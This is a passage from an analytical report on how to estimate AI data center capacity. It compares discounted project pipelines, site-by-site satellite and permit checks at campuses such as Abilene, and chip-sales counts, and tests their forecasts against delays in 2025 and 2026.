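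Of the original capacity, 43% got past the study fee, and 43% of that got past the contract, leaving 19%. These figures are much better evidence than any analyst's score because they record what developers did with their own money. Developers dropped 17 GW when faced with a fee smaller than the price of a house, which they would hardly have noticed if they were about to spend billions of dollars. Some may have been serious and dropped out because they disliked the contract they knew was coming, but that probably doesn't explain all 17 GW.

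Critics in Ohio reasonably question the 30 GW figure. In *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, Evans quotes the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, who says that AEP Ohio gave the figure to the media but never used it for planning. If he is right, the fall to 5.6 GW shows how inflated the publicized figure was but didn't change the forecasts that affect household bills. Documents from AEP, the parent company, partly support him. AEP explained to PJM, the regional grid operator, that its forecasts started with about 35 GW of requests in Ohio, kept only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and counted 60% of what was left. By that method, a gigawatt from Redfield would enter the forecast as 600 MW at most.

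The 19% also leaves out developers who had committed earlier. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the new terms took effect, which brings its total to 17.9 GW. If those contracts were separate from the 30 GW, developers have now signed for about 42% of the capacity they requested, well above Bernstein's 34%. However, a contract is only a promise to take power at some point in the next decade.

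A developer that leaves AEP Ohio's queue may still build in Indiana, or generate its own power with gas engines. The utility can't tell those cases from a project that was never real. It doesn't need to for its own purposes, but anyone counting capacity across the whole country does.

### Texas asks, and the queue grows

Texas took a similar approach with Senate Bill 6, which requires proof of site control and a study fee. Requests still rose, from 446 GW in April 2026 to about 474 GW by the summer. If most of the queue were speculative, one might expect requests to have fallen, as they did in Ohio.

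This doesn't show that the Texas requests are real, and the grid operator, ERCOT, doesn't believe them. ERCOT's forecasts imply that the state must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT says the forecasts are wrong because of the flood of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). As of April, developers had submitted no studies for 72% of the queue, so most of it had probably not been tested against the new requirements.

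Texas charges at least as much as Ohio for a study, so the fee alone can't explain why Ohio's queue collapsed while Texas's grew. Ohio also set a short deadline, and applicants there faced an expensive contract after the study. In *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of 17 markets, BloombergNEF similarly found stronger evidence for making applicants risk money than for requiring them to meet basic standards of readiness. It found no evidence yet that the new Texas process has helped.

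In that process, called Batch Zero, ERCOT studies a first group of projects together. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, says about 14 GW is likely to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). But in August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections and ordered an audit of the whole queue. Developers who fail to disclose who owns and finances their projects could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The audit should be a better test than Senate Bill 6, because a developer can't pass it by doing nothing.

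The audit could also make real projects look speculative. Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that BloombergNEF warned the audit might delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion. If a developer moves to another state to avoid the wait, its request will disappear from the queue, just as a speculative one would.

### The share that hardly moves

Bernstein's model rated 33% of announced capacity as credible in July, 35% in August and 34% in October, while the total announced grew from 411 GW to 586 GW. The stable share doesn't show that the model can identify speculative projects, because a model that accepted a third of whatever developers announced would produce the same result. Credible capacity rose from about 136 GW in July to 199 GW in October, and that increase of 63 GW exceeds the capacity of all data centers in operation. If the new announcements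 were mostly speculative, the model's estimate grew along with the speculation it was supposed to exclude.

Bernstein could reply that good projects were multiplying too. Its April tracker showed that hyperscalers' plans had nearly doubled since the start of the year, to 44 GW. That may well be the explanation, but there are no outcomes yet to test it against. The 68% and the 5% are predictions, and the weights in the developer score are choices. Bernstein also allows five to ten years for its 199 GW to be built, so nobody can prove it wrong before 2031. A forecaster who needs a number for late 2028 would get 40 GW by spreading the construction evenly over ten years, or 80 GW over five.

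Counts of capacity under construction go out of date, so they can understate how much will be built. In April 2026, CleanTechnica relayed a count showing that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due to open in 2027 was under construction. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported 40 campuses in advanced construction that together had more than 24 GW due in 2027. The lists may differ in coverage, but it would have been much too hasty in April to dismiss the 15 GW not yet under construction.

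### One rate, thousands of sites

Even if 34% turns out to be exactly right, it is a poor guide to individual projects. It would put Redfield at 340 MW, a size nobody plans to build. The developer has land and power for 100 MW and hopes for 1 GW. It would also put Data City and GW Ranch at 1.7 GW each, although Amazon backs only GW Ranch.

Scoring the developers helps, but it can fail on the same pair. In August 2025, GW Ranch was a huge plan from a little-known company with no famous tenant, and a scorecard like Bernstein's would probably have marked it down. Tenants often stay secret until late in a project, so a model that penalizes projects without a known tenant will also penalize some that have one.

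The 8,858 projects do not fail independently, because the same lenders finance many of them and the same few customers rent them. Errors at single sites therefore don't mostly cancel out in a national total, as they would if the failures were unrelated. In October 2026, bonds that had paid for well-known data centers were trading far below face value, 观察者网 reports, and more than 1,000 American communities had tried to pause or restrict construction that year. Bernstein had predicted in July that cancellations would accelerate into 2027, according to ANI's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*. If credit dries up, the share of the 497 GW that gets built could fall everywhere at once, from the quarter that Bernstein expects to a tenth.

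A company deciding how many transformers to make can tolerate uncertainty about which announced data centers will be built, because it sells to the whole market. But a utility in Pecos County has to know whether to build a line to one site, GW Ranch.

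## The view that checking each site removes most of the error

A utility that wants to know about GW Ranch can find out who owns the land, whether anyone has ordered turbines and whether a contractor has cleared the ground. Some trackers make these checks for every large project, and they think the skeptics' percentages correct a mistake that only careless trackers make.

They reason that an empty announcement distorts a count only if somebody includes it. Building a gigawatt campus requires land, permits, a power supply and a year or more of visible construction. A tracker who checks for these can drop the projects that lack them, and then does not need to discount the rest.

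Knuhtsen and colleagues make this case most bluntly. In spring 2026, news outlets repeated a claim that half of the US data center capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from Sightline Climate's estimate that developers expected to open about 12 GW in 2026 but had only about 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They think Sightline's list consists mainly of big, well-publicized projects, which slip more than others, and that many of the "delayed" projects never had a chance of opening in 2026. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation.

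A steady forecast can still be wrong, and the writers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the model behind this one. But their diagnosis fits the estimates that counted Cloudburst's whole campus as opening in 2026, a mistake that forecasters could have avoided without satellite images.

These analysts doubt announced projects at least as much as the skeptics do. In Texas, they dismiss 311 GW of roughly 410 GW of requests as phantom demand, a larger share than Bernstein rejects on its own list. Unlike the skeptics, they say they know which projects are real.

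### How Epoch AI checks a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the work into discovery, research and analysis, and then compares the results with other evidence.

The staff start with news and company announcements, but they find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

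A planned site goes on the list only if construction has started and the staff think it has a significant chance of completion. Anyone with a recent image can check the first condition, but the second is a judgment. Data City doesn't qualify because construction hasn't started. If the developer of the hypothetical Redfield campus had started construction on the first 100 MW, the campus would qualify, but the staff would still have to decide what to record for the other 900 MW.

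In the research stage, the staff look for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The staff also search local permit databases. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air permit. The application may include blueprints, the number of buildings, and the owner's name.

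The analysis turns cooling equipment into an estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling has to be large enough to remove it:

*IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*Facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. This check isn't possible at most sites. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between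 71 and 140 MW.

If the staff know how many chips a site has, they can estimate its power without relying on the cooling equipment. They multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. They trust this method more but can rarely use it. Usually they work backward from power to chips, assuming that the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. Any error in the power estimate or in that assumption also affects the compute estimate.

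Finally, the staff compare whatever estimates they have. For Abilene they had six, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and they settled on 147 MW. Across eight buildings, the total is between 1.1 and 1.5 GW, so even at the best-documented campus in the Stargate program, it can vary by 400 MW depending on the source.

### What SemiAnalysis asks of a project

The test that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe can pass a project before anyone breaks ground. They consider a project past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two, and preferably three, of these:

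- Land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement.
- A defined source of power, meaning a grid connection or generators that the developer has procured.
- Approved permits, including air permits if the site will generate its own power.

People who check each site also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because suppliers want deposits, which means the developer has committed money. Several major manufacturers of electrical equipment have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, and suppliers quote three to five years for one part of a large transformer. A developer who promises to open a data center in 2028 but hasn't ordered a transformer by late 2026 will probably be late.

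Redfield's first 100 MW would do well on this test, and the other 900 MW would fail it. That is a much more useful answer than the 340 MW Bernstein's average would give.

Real projects are harder to score. In the fall of 2025, Stargate's New Mexico campus had county approval, a lease with Oracle and a contract for a gas pipeline, so a generous checker might have given it the top score. A stricter checker would also have read the air permit applications, in which the turbines for one of the two planned power plants were described as whichever models were available to buy, so nobody had secured them. The applicants also requested a limit for each plant of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution, but the state calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons.

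In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead. Fuel cells pollute less but still need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline's route, so Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power to 2029. Oracle told investors on its September 2026 earnings call that construction at the site was going well. Two weeks later, Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported that the company had formally notified the developer of energy delays under the contract clause covering events outside a party's control.

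SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* checks more than 5,000 facilities this way. It tracks each one through five stages: land and permits, ground broken, shell and fit-out, energized, and live computing load. For the later stages, it uses utility filings, power data from public records requests, and chip shipments. The firm's analysts also order satellite images of particular sites on chosen days, visit some sites, and read the social media pages of local opponents.

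### The ladder of evidence

Both organizations give more weight to evidence that costs a developer more to produce. The table lists the types of evidence from cheapest to most expensive, although they often appear in a different order in real projects.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | How trackers misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | A company wants publicity for a plan | Land, power, money and customers | Counting the final size on the first opening date |
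| Land record | Someone controls the site | Whether the owner will build, and what | Counting every spare plot as a project |
| Connection agreement | A utility has agreed to supply a stated load | When the power will arrive, and who will use it | Confusing it with a request to connect |
| Air permit | A regulator allows certain generators | Whether anyone has bought them | Treating backup capacity as the size of the site |
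| Cleared ground | Someone has paid for work to start | The final size, and whether work will continue | Counting the whole campus as under construction |
| Roof | A building exists | Power and equipment | Counting an empty shell as operating |
| Cooling units | Fitting-out is well advanced | Whether there are chips inside | Mistaking one type of cooling for another |
| Energized substation | The site can draw power | How much it draws | Treating the substation's capacity as the load |
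| Chips | Computing equipment has arrived | Whether it is running, and for whom | Counting deliveries as working capacity |

Even finding the right document can be difficult. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions 312 pages on Abilene in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center, which a search for OpenAI or Stargate could easily miss. Generator size can also give a misleading estimate of a site's capacity. Developers often install enough backup power for the whole site, but Epoch AI notes that they sometimes install much less, and that this is increasingly common at the largest sites.

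Construction is much stronger evidence than paperwork, but developers can stop building after they start. In June 2026, ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026) ("Crusoe signs contracts for almost 5 GW of AI data centers") reported that Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, had paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at its client's request. An image taken the day before the pause would have suggested that the campus was on track.

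A finished exterior is weaker evidence of computing capacity than it seems. Bloomberg's *Data Centers in Nvidia's Hometown Stand Empty Awaiting Power* (2025) describes two data centers in Santa Clara, California, that may sit empty for years. Digital Realty applied to build one of them in 2019. Six years later, the exterior was finished but held no equipment, and the local utility expected to complete its upgrade no earlier than 2028, according to Government Technology. Digital Realty typically spends only 20–25% of the final construction cost on a shell, The Real Deal (2025) reports. In Epoch AI's model, chips cost about twice as much as everything else combined, so on those figures an empty shell represents perhaps 6–8% of the cost of an AI data center.

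Missing cooling units are better evidence than installed ones, because a building that needs chillers and has none can't be running a full load of AI chips, while a building with chillers may still not be running one. In September 2025, an executive in charge of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius said the first 50 MW building was about to be ready. Knuhtsen and colleagues could see only enough chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof that month, and the second batch was still not in place in mid-December. At Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific had several buildings with no chillers in late October 2025, two months before it was due to finish delivering 250 MW across its sites.

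A substation may be older than the data center beside it. The first one at Abilene dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared the land. Even official permission to draw power doesn't mean that a site is using it. ERCOT's April 2026 figures include 3.2 GW of approved but inactive users.

Satellite images cannot show which chips are in a building. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the staff had attributed 129,000 H100 chips to five existing Meta data centers in the Prometheus campus. An industry expert told them that the chips were somewhere else, and that a tent they had counted was not for AI. They cut their estimate for the finished campus from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million.

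### Abilene, building by building

Contractors began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. A tracker who waited for the press release would have recorded the site late, whereas the usual error is to count sites too early.

By June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers, and OpenAI said Oracle had started delivering racks of chips. But interior work was not due to finish until September, so Epoch AI did not yet count the building. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the first phase (Buildings 1 and 2) was live. Cleanview also says the first 200 MW was energized in September. Epoch AI counted only Building 1, with 103 MW of IT power. In a satellite image from four days before the announcement, cars were parked in neat rows outside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment surrounded Building 2. The accounts are compatible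 if the whole phase had power but only one building was in full use.

For Building 2, Epoch AI chose December 24, the completion date in a state filing. An image from January 15 supports that choice, because by then Building 2 looked as finished as its neighbor.

The same kind of evidence misled the staff about Buildings 3 and 4. Both looked complete in an image from late March 2026, and the completion date given for Building 4 in a filing had already passed. On April 17, Epoch AI published an estimate that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Two buildings have about that much IT power, or about 0.3 GW of facility power, so Epoch AI halved its estimate. The March image had shown fewer cars outside Buildings 3 and 4 than outside the first two, which was a clue that they were not yet operating.

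Epoch AI now dates Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, mainly by allowing another month after Oracle's post. Cleanview, relying on a press release from Crusoe, reports that the buildings were still not online in June. Oracle's chip deliveries suggest that Epoch AI's date is at least a few weeks too early for Building 4. Oracle said on its September earnings call that it had delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That puts deliveries from March to May at about 69,000. At 50,000 chips per building, those would have filled Building 3 and less than half of Building 4, assuming the first two buildings were already full.

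The two quarters total 200,000 chips, enough for four buildings. This fits Oracle's statement on the same call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or six times 103 MW.

All of these figures come from companies with a stake in the project, but grid data provide an independent check. By late August 2026, the highest hourly load at two substations next to the campus was about 400 MW above the previous year's peak, according to FactSet (2026). That is close to the 441 MW that Buildings 2, 3 and 4 would add at full power, at 147 MW each. The substation data can't show exactly how much power the campus used, because Abilene also has 360 MW of gas turbines on site.

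Checking a site's power can also reveal a wrong chip count. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives the finished campus 800,000 processors, twice as many as Epoch AI does, because it counts each of 400,000 "GB200s" as two. With 824 MW of IT power, each processor would have about 1 kilowatt. After Epoch AI's usual allowance for the rest of the server and the network, less than 600 watts would remain for the processor itself. A B200 is rated at 1,000 watts or more, so the lower count is almost certainly right.

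The last two buildings are less certain. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September. Epoch AI assumed that it would take the same seven months to start operating, and so dated it to November 1. But with Epoch AI's revised date for Building 3, the gap is eight months, which would move Building 8 to late November. In a statement that month, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete", which also suggests that November 1 was too early. A cautious tracker would record 618 MW as confirmed and the other 206 MW as probable.

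### Where site checks fall short

A permit describes what a developer planned when it applied. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, and the paperwork alone would not have revealed that. Completion dates in filings also need interpretation. Epoch AI added six months to them at the Shackelford County campus to allow for installing and testing equipment, but added nothing for Building 2 at Abilene. For Milam County, it had so little information that it used a typical construction time. Other sites had taken about two to two and a half years to go from cleared land to 1 GW, which pointed to the start of 2028, but Epoch AI chose the end of that year because delays are more common than early finishes. That seems sensible, but it shows how much judgment goes into a date that looks precise on a chart.

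Cooling equipment isn't always visible or easy to identify. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less viable as chips use more power in less space. At Fairwater, Epoch AI's staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They rejected that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible.

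Outsiders can find these weaknesses because Epoch AI publishes its reasoning and its corrections. They can't do the same for SemiAnalysis, which sells its model as an Excel workbook. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that their full method "is not disclosed publicly". A customer can compare old forecasts with what happened, and that may be enough for an investor. But a government that has to defend a decision in public would find it awkward to rely on a figure without being able to show how it was calculated.

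The rule that keeps Data City off Epoch AI's list also excludes real projects that haven't started construction. Such a rule can undercount even the following year, as the April 2026 count for 2027 probably did, and it is little help for 2032. In mid-November 2026, the list had 76 operating sites and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

SemiAnalysis forecasts as far as 2032. But Knuhtsen and colleagues place early projects in 2028 or later, leave out those they consider unlikely, and accept that developers have announced more than they can deliver. Many of the sites planned for those later years have no roofs or chillers to inspect, so the analysts have to guess how many early projects will be built, much as Bernstein does with its 497 GW.

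## The view that counts should start from chips

When there are no more buildings to inspect, a forecaster can count chips instead. A campus with permits but no chips has no computing capacity, and few companies make the chips. Epoch AI tracks six chip designers and thinks all the others together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Bernstein, by contrast, had to judge 8,858 projects in North America alone.

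Counting chips also avoids some of the errors in project lists. BorderPlex, STACK, Oracle and OpenAI can all announce the same New Mexico campus, but Nvidia sells each chip only once. A company can announce a gigawatt of capacity for almost nothing, while a recent Nvidia chip costs more than $30,000, and Nvidia has to report the revenue to its shareholders. People who start from chips therefore estimate total capacity from sales and use project lists only to work out where the chips are.

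Comparing planned data centers with the total chip supply can reveal impossible plans without any site checks. BloombergNEF estimates that forecast chip sales would fill at most 325 GW of new data centers worldwide between 2023 and 2033. The data centers in the Texas connection queue alone would need more than that. Much of the queue would have no chips even if Texas got every AI chip in the world.

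### From revenue to computing power

The basic calculation has two steps:

*Chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price*

*H100-equivalents = chips sold × (the chip's peak speed ÷ an H100's peak speed)*

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the average price of the main Blackwell model at $33,000 to $42,000, so Nvidia sold roughly 260,000 to 330,000 of them. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 650,000 to 830,000 H100s.

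Google's chips, called TPUs, take more guesswork because Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, mostly for its own use. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, takes the 65–70% that comes from custom processors, and subtracts what other customers spend. It estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of making one and Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

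When Epoch AI matches chips to data centers, it allows three months between a chip's sale and its first use, because sales data show only when the chip was sold.

Nvidia has provided a good test of the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but the model's total in H100-equivalents was about 7% too low because it undercounted Blackwells, which are more powerful.

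The estimate for Amazon was much worse. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and a month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Amazon designs these chips for its own data centers, so Epoch AI had no sales revenue to start from and relied on evidence from two large campuses. A supporter of chip counting could fairly blame the error on working backward from sites, but the case also shows that chip counting is weakest when a company uses the chips it designs.

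Even with the right number of chips, an estimate of computing power can be wrong. Epoch AI reports that one revision to the TPU model raised the estimated number of chips by about 5% but their computing power by 36%, because Google had moved to more powerful chips sooner than previously assumed. The ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the staff can also check whether suppliers made enough memory, packaging and silicon wafers for the estimated number of chips.

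### What site lists miss

Dividing the compute at listed sites by the total compute implied by chip sales gives an estimate of how much a site list covers. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that its own list covers 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A tracker can therefore check every project carefully and still miss about half of the real capacity.

Removing false projects can even make a total less accurate. Suppose a country has 100 GW of working AI data centers, and a tracker has found 46 GW of them but also counted 10 GW that doesn't exist, for a total of 56 GW. Deleting the false projects makes the list better for finding data centers, but it lowers the total to 46 GW, which is further from the country's actual capacity.

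Most of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI's list doesn't cover. The list concentrates on the United States, leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and misses many data centers below 100 MW. Some of the missing chips may not be running anywhere, since Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips and some new ones go uninstalled for more than a quarter.

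Site lists have trouble catching up because the total keeps growing. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites. By the end of November, it listed 99 sites, but coverage had risen only two percentage points.

The two counts being compared partly depend on each other. Epoch AI infers many sites' chips from their owners' purchases, and its figures for Amazon's and xAI's purchases come partly from their sites. Epoch's staff say they use only the independent parts of the data to avoid circular reasoning, but a mistake about which chips a company bought could still affect both counts.

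Chip counts can also show who owns the compute and roughly where it is. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### BloombergNEF's two forecasts

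In July 2026, BloombergNEF published a forecast based on US data center projects alongside a scenario based on chip sales. In the chip scenario, the United States adds 207 GW between 2023 and 2033, 63 GW (44%) more than the project forecast of about 144 GW. The gap is already 42 GW in 2030, according to Utility Dive.

BloombergNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints. The chip scenario assumes that only chip sales limit construction, while the project forecast accounts for the difficulty of getting power. BloombergNEF adds that the real shortfall is larger, because the chip scenario leaves out data center capacity used for anything other than AI.

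It suggests four ways the gap could close. Owners could replace old chips sooner, put more of them abroad, or buy fewer than expected. In any of those cases, the project forecast could be right about US capacity, and a tracker who relied on chips would overestimate it. Fourth, developers could build at an unprecedented rate, in which case the project forecast is too low.

The gap depends heavily on where the chips are installed. BloombergNEF expects the United States to host 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power demand, according to Tom's Hardware. If the US share were 50%, the chip scenario would fall to about 163 GW and the gap to 19 GW. If it were 72%, as Epoch AI estimates for compute since 2022, the gap would grow to about 90 GW. We can't tell from chip makers' revenue which share is right.

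The project forecast also has a weakness, since it rises when developers announce more capacity. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52% in about seven months, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had added 101 GW to the pipeline. Some of that increase may be real, but a forecaster who distrusts announcements has good reason to want a second estimate.

### Chips with nowhere to plug in

The most serious objection to counting chips is that many may sit unused. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has complained of having chips that he could not plug in. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported a warning from Morgan Stanley, relayed by 观察者网, that more than half of the AI servers sold from 2026 to 2028 may have nowhere to plug in.

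That fraction appears to assume that nobody finds a way around the shortage. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley projected a US shortfall of 38 GW for those years before any workarounds. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* puts US demand at 74 GW by 2028, and 38 GW is just over half of that. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported that the bank expected a shortfall of 9 to 18 GW after workarounds, or 12–25% of the power needed, which would still leave many chips idle.

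Even modest delays matter because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the average wait before chips start running would determine what share of all compute ever sold was running.

| Wait between sale and use | Share of all compute sold that is running |
|---|---|
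| 3 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 9 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 40% |

A tracker who assumed a wait of three months when the true figure was a year would double the running capacity by mistake.

Supporters of chip counting can reply that companies won't keep buying expensive chips they can't use. If the wait to use them gets much longer, companies will probably buy fewer, and the drop will show up in the sellers' revenue. Developers can also generate power on site, and SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

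Whether idle chips count as an error also depends on who is counting. They draw no power, so a grid planner can ignore them until somebody has a place to install them, but a treaty monitor can't. A state with a warehouse full of chips could use them as soon as it had a powered building, and a satellite image of its data centers would not reveal them.

### Sales that haven't happened yet

Revenue only covers chips that companies have already sold, so anyone using chips to estimate capacity in 2030 has to predict sales, and these predictions can be as inflated as announced gigawatts. The power shortfalls above also depend on sales predictions. *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) reports that the bank raised its projected shortfall from 44 GW to 47 GW after analysts expected Nvidia to sell more chips.

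Chip makers miss their targets, as developers do. Intel missed a 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, then told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. In mid-2025, it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts Intel reached the new target. In China, Cambricon reportedly aims to sell 500,000 chips in 2026, after selling about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025.

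Speculative projects could also inflate chip forecasts. 观察者网 warns that suppliers may be making chips for data centers that nobody will build. If chip makers plan their output around developers' announcements, forecasts of chips and of data centers could be wrong for the same reason. This is a worse problem for forecasts than for counts of past sales. A developer that can't finance its campus probably can't pay for the chips either, and if it does buy them, it can sell them to someone with the electricity to run them.

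Chip supply has also become less informative as a ceiling. London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025) compared forecasts of data center demand with the number of chips that factories could make. Forecast demand in 77% of the US power market would have required 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, even with optimistic growth in manufacturing. A year later, according to Latitude Media, BloombergNEF found that manufacturers were on course to make more than enough chips to meet demand.

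Both findings may be right, since the consultancy tested the headline forecasts from grid operators and utilities while BloombergNEF used its own. Either way, a ceiling of 207 GW for the United States means developers can't build the whole Texas queue, but it doesn't show whether they will build a tenth or a quarter of the 497 GW on Bernstein's list.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smuggling makes it harder to say which country has the chips, but it barely affects the world total, because Nvidia records the revenue wherever a chip ends up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

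The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each is likely to sell and gives about 700,000. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%. The largest cases are also uncertain. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI doesn't assume that all the missing chips reached China.

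Customs records help only a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. That mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but records can also disagree without any smuggling. The US and Taiwan both reported about $13 billion of trade in AI-related equipment for July 2025, but they divided it differently among three customs codes, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Comparing only one code would have shown a discrepancy even though no chips were missing.

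China's own production is poorly measured as well. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed, but calls its own ranges for the number of Huawei chips "relatively unprincipled".

These errors matter little for the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so even doubling Huawei's output would raise the total by less than 4%. The errors matter far more to a government that wants to know how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips raises the total to 1.5 million under the low estimate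 of smuggling and 2.8 million under the high estimate.

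## How well the methods predicted what was built

The capacity that developers promised for 2025 and 2026 provides the first good test of cutting the total, checking each site and counting chips. People also argued publicly about how much of the 2026 capacity would open on time, and many of them confused late data centers with canceled ones.

### How "delayed" became "canceled"

The argument began in February 2026, when Sightline Climate's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) estimated that at least 16 GW of data center capacity was due to open worldwide that year, across roughly 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang wrote that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% of the capacity was late.

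Sightline based that range on what had happened in 2025, not on its construction count. A developer who needs at least 12 months to build and hasn't started by late February can't finish by December, so by the construction count nearly 70% of the capacity should have been late. The range implies that 8–11 GW would open on time, including at least 3 GW at sites where Sightline could see no construction. Either some developers would have to build exceptionally fast, or the construction count was too low.

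In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects due to open ran late, and developers quietly moved the dates of another 10%. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline as giving the 26% once as a share of projects and once as a share of capacity. Those shares are rarely equal, because a 1 GW campus and a 50 MW site each count as one project. The 2025 result is therefore probably no more precise than "about a quarter."

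Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported that only nine of the 777 projects on Sightline's list had been canceled. A record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, and Sightline's analyst said 2026 was on track to beat it.

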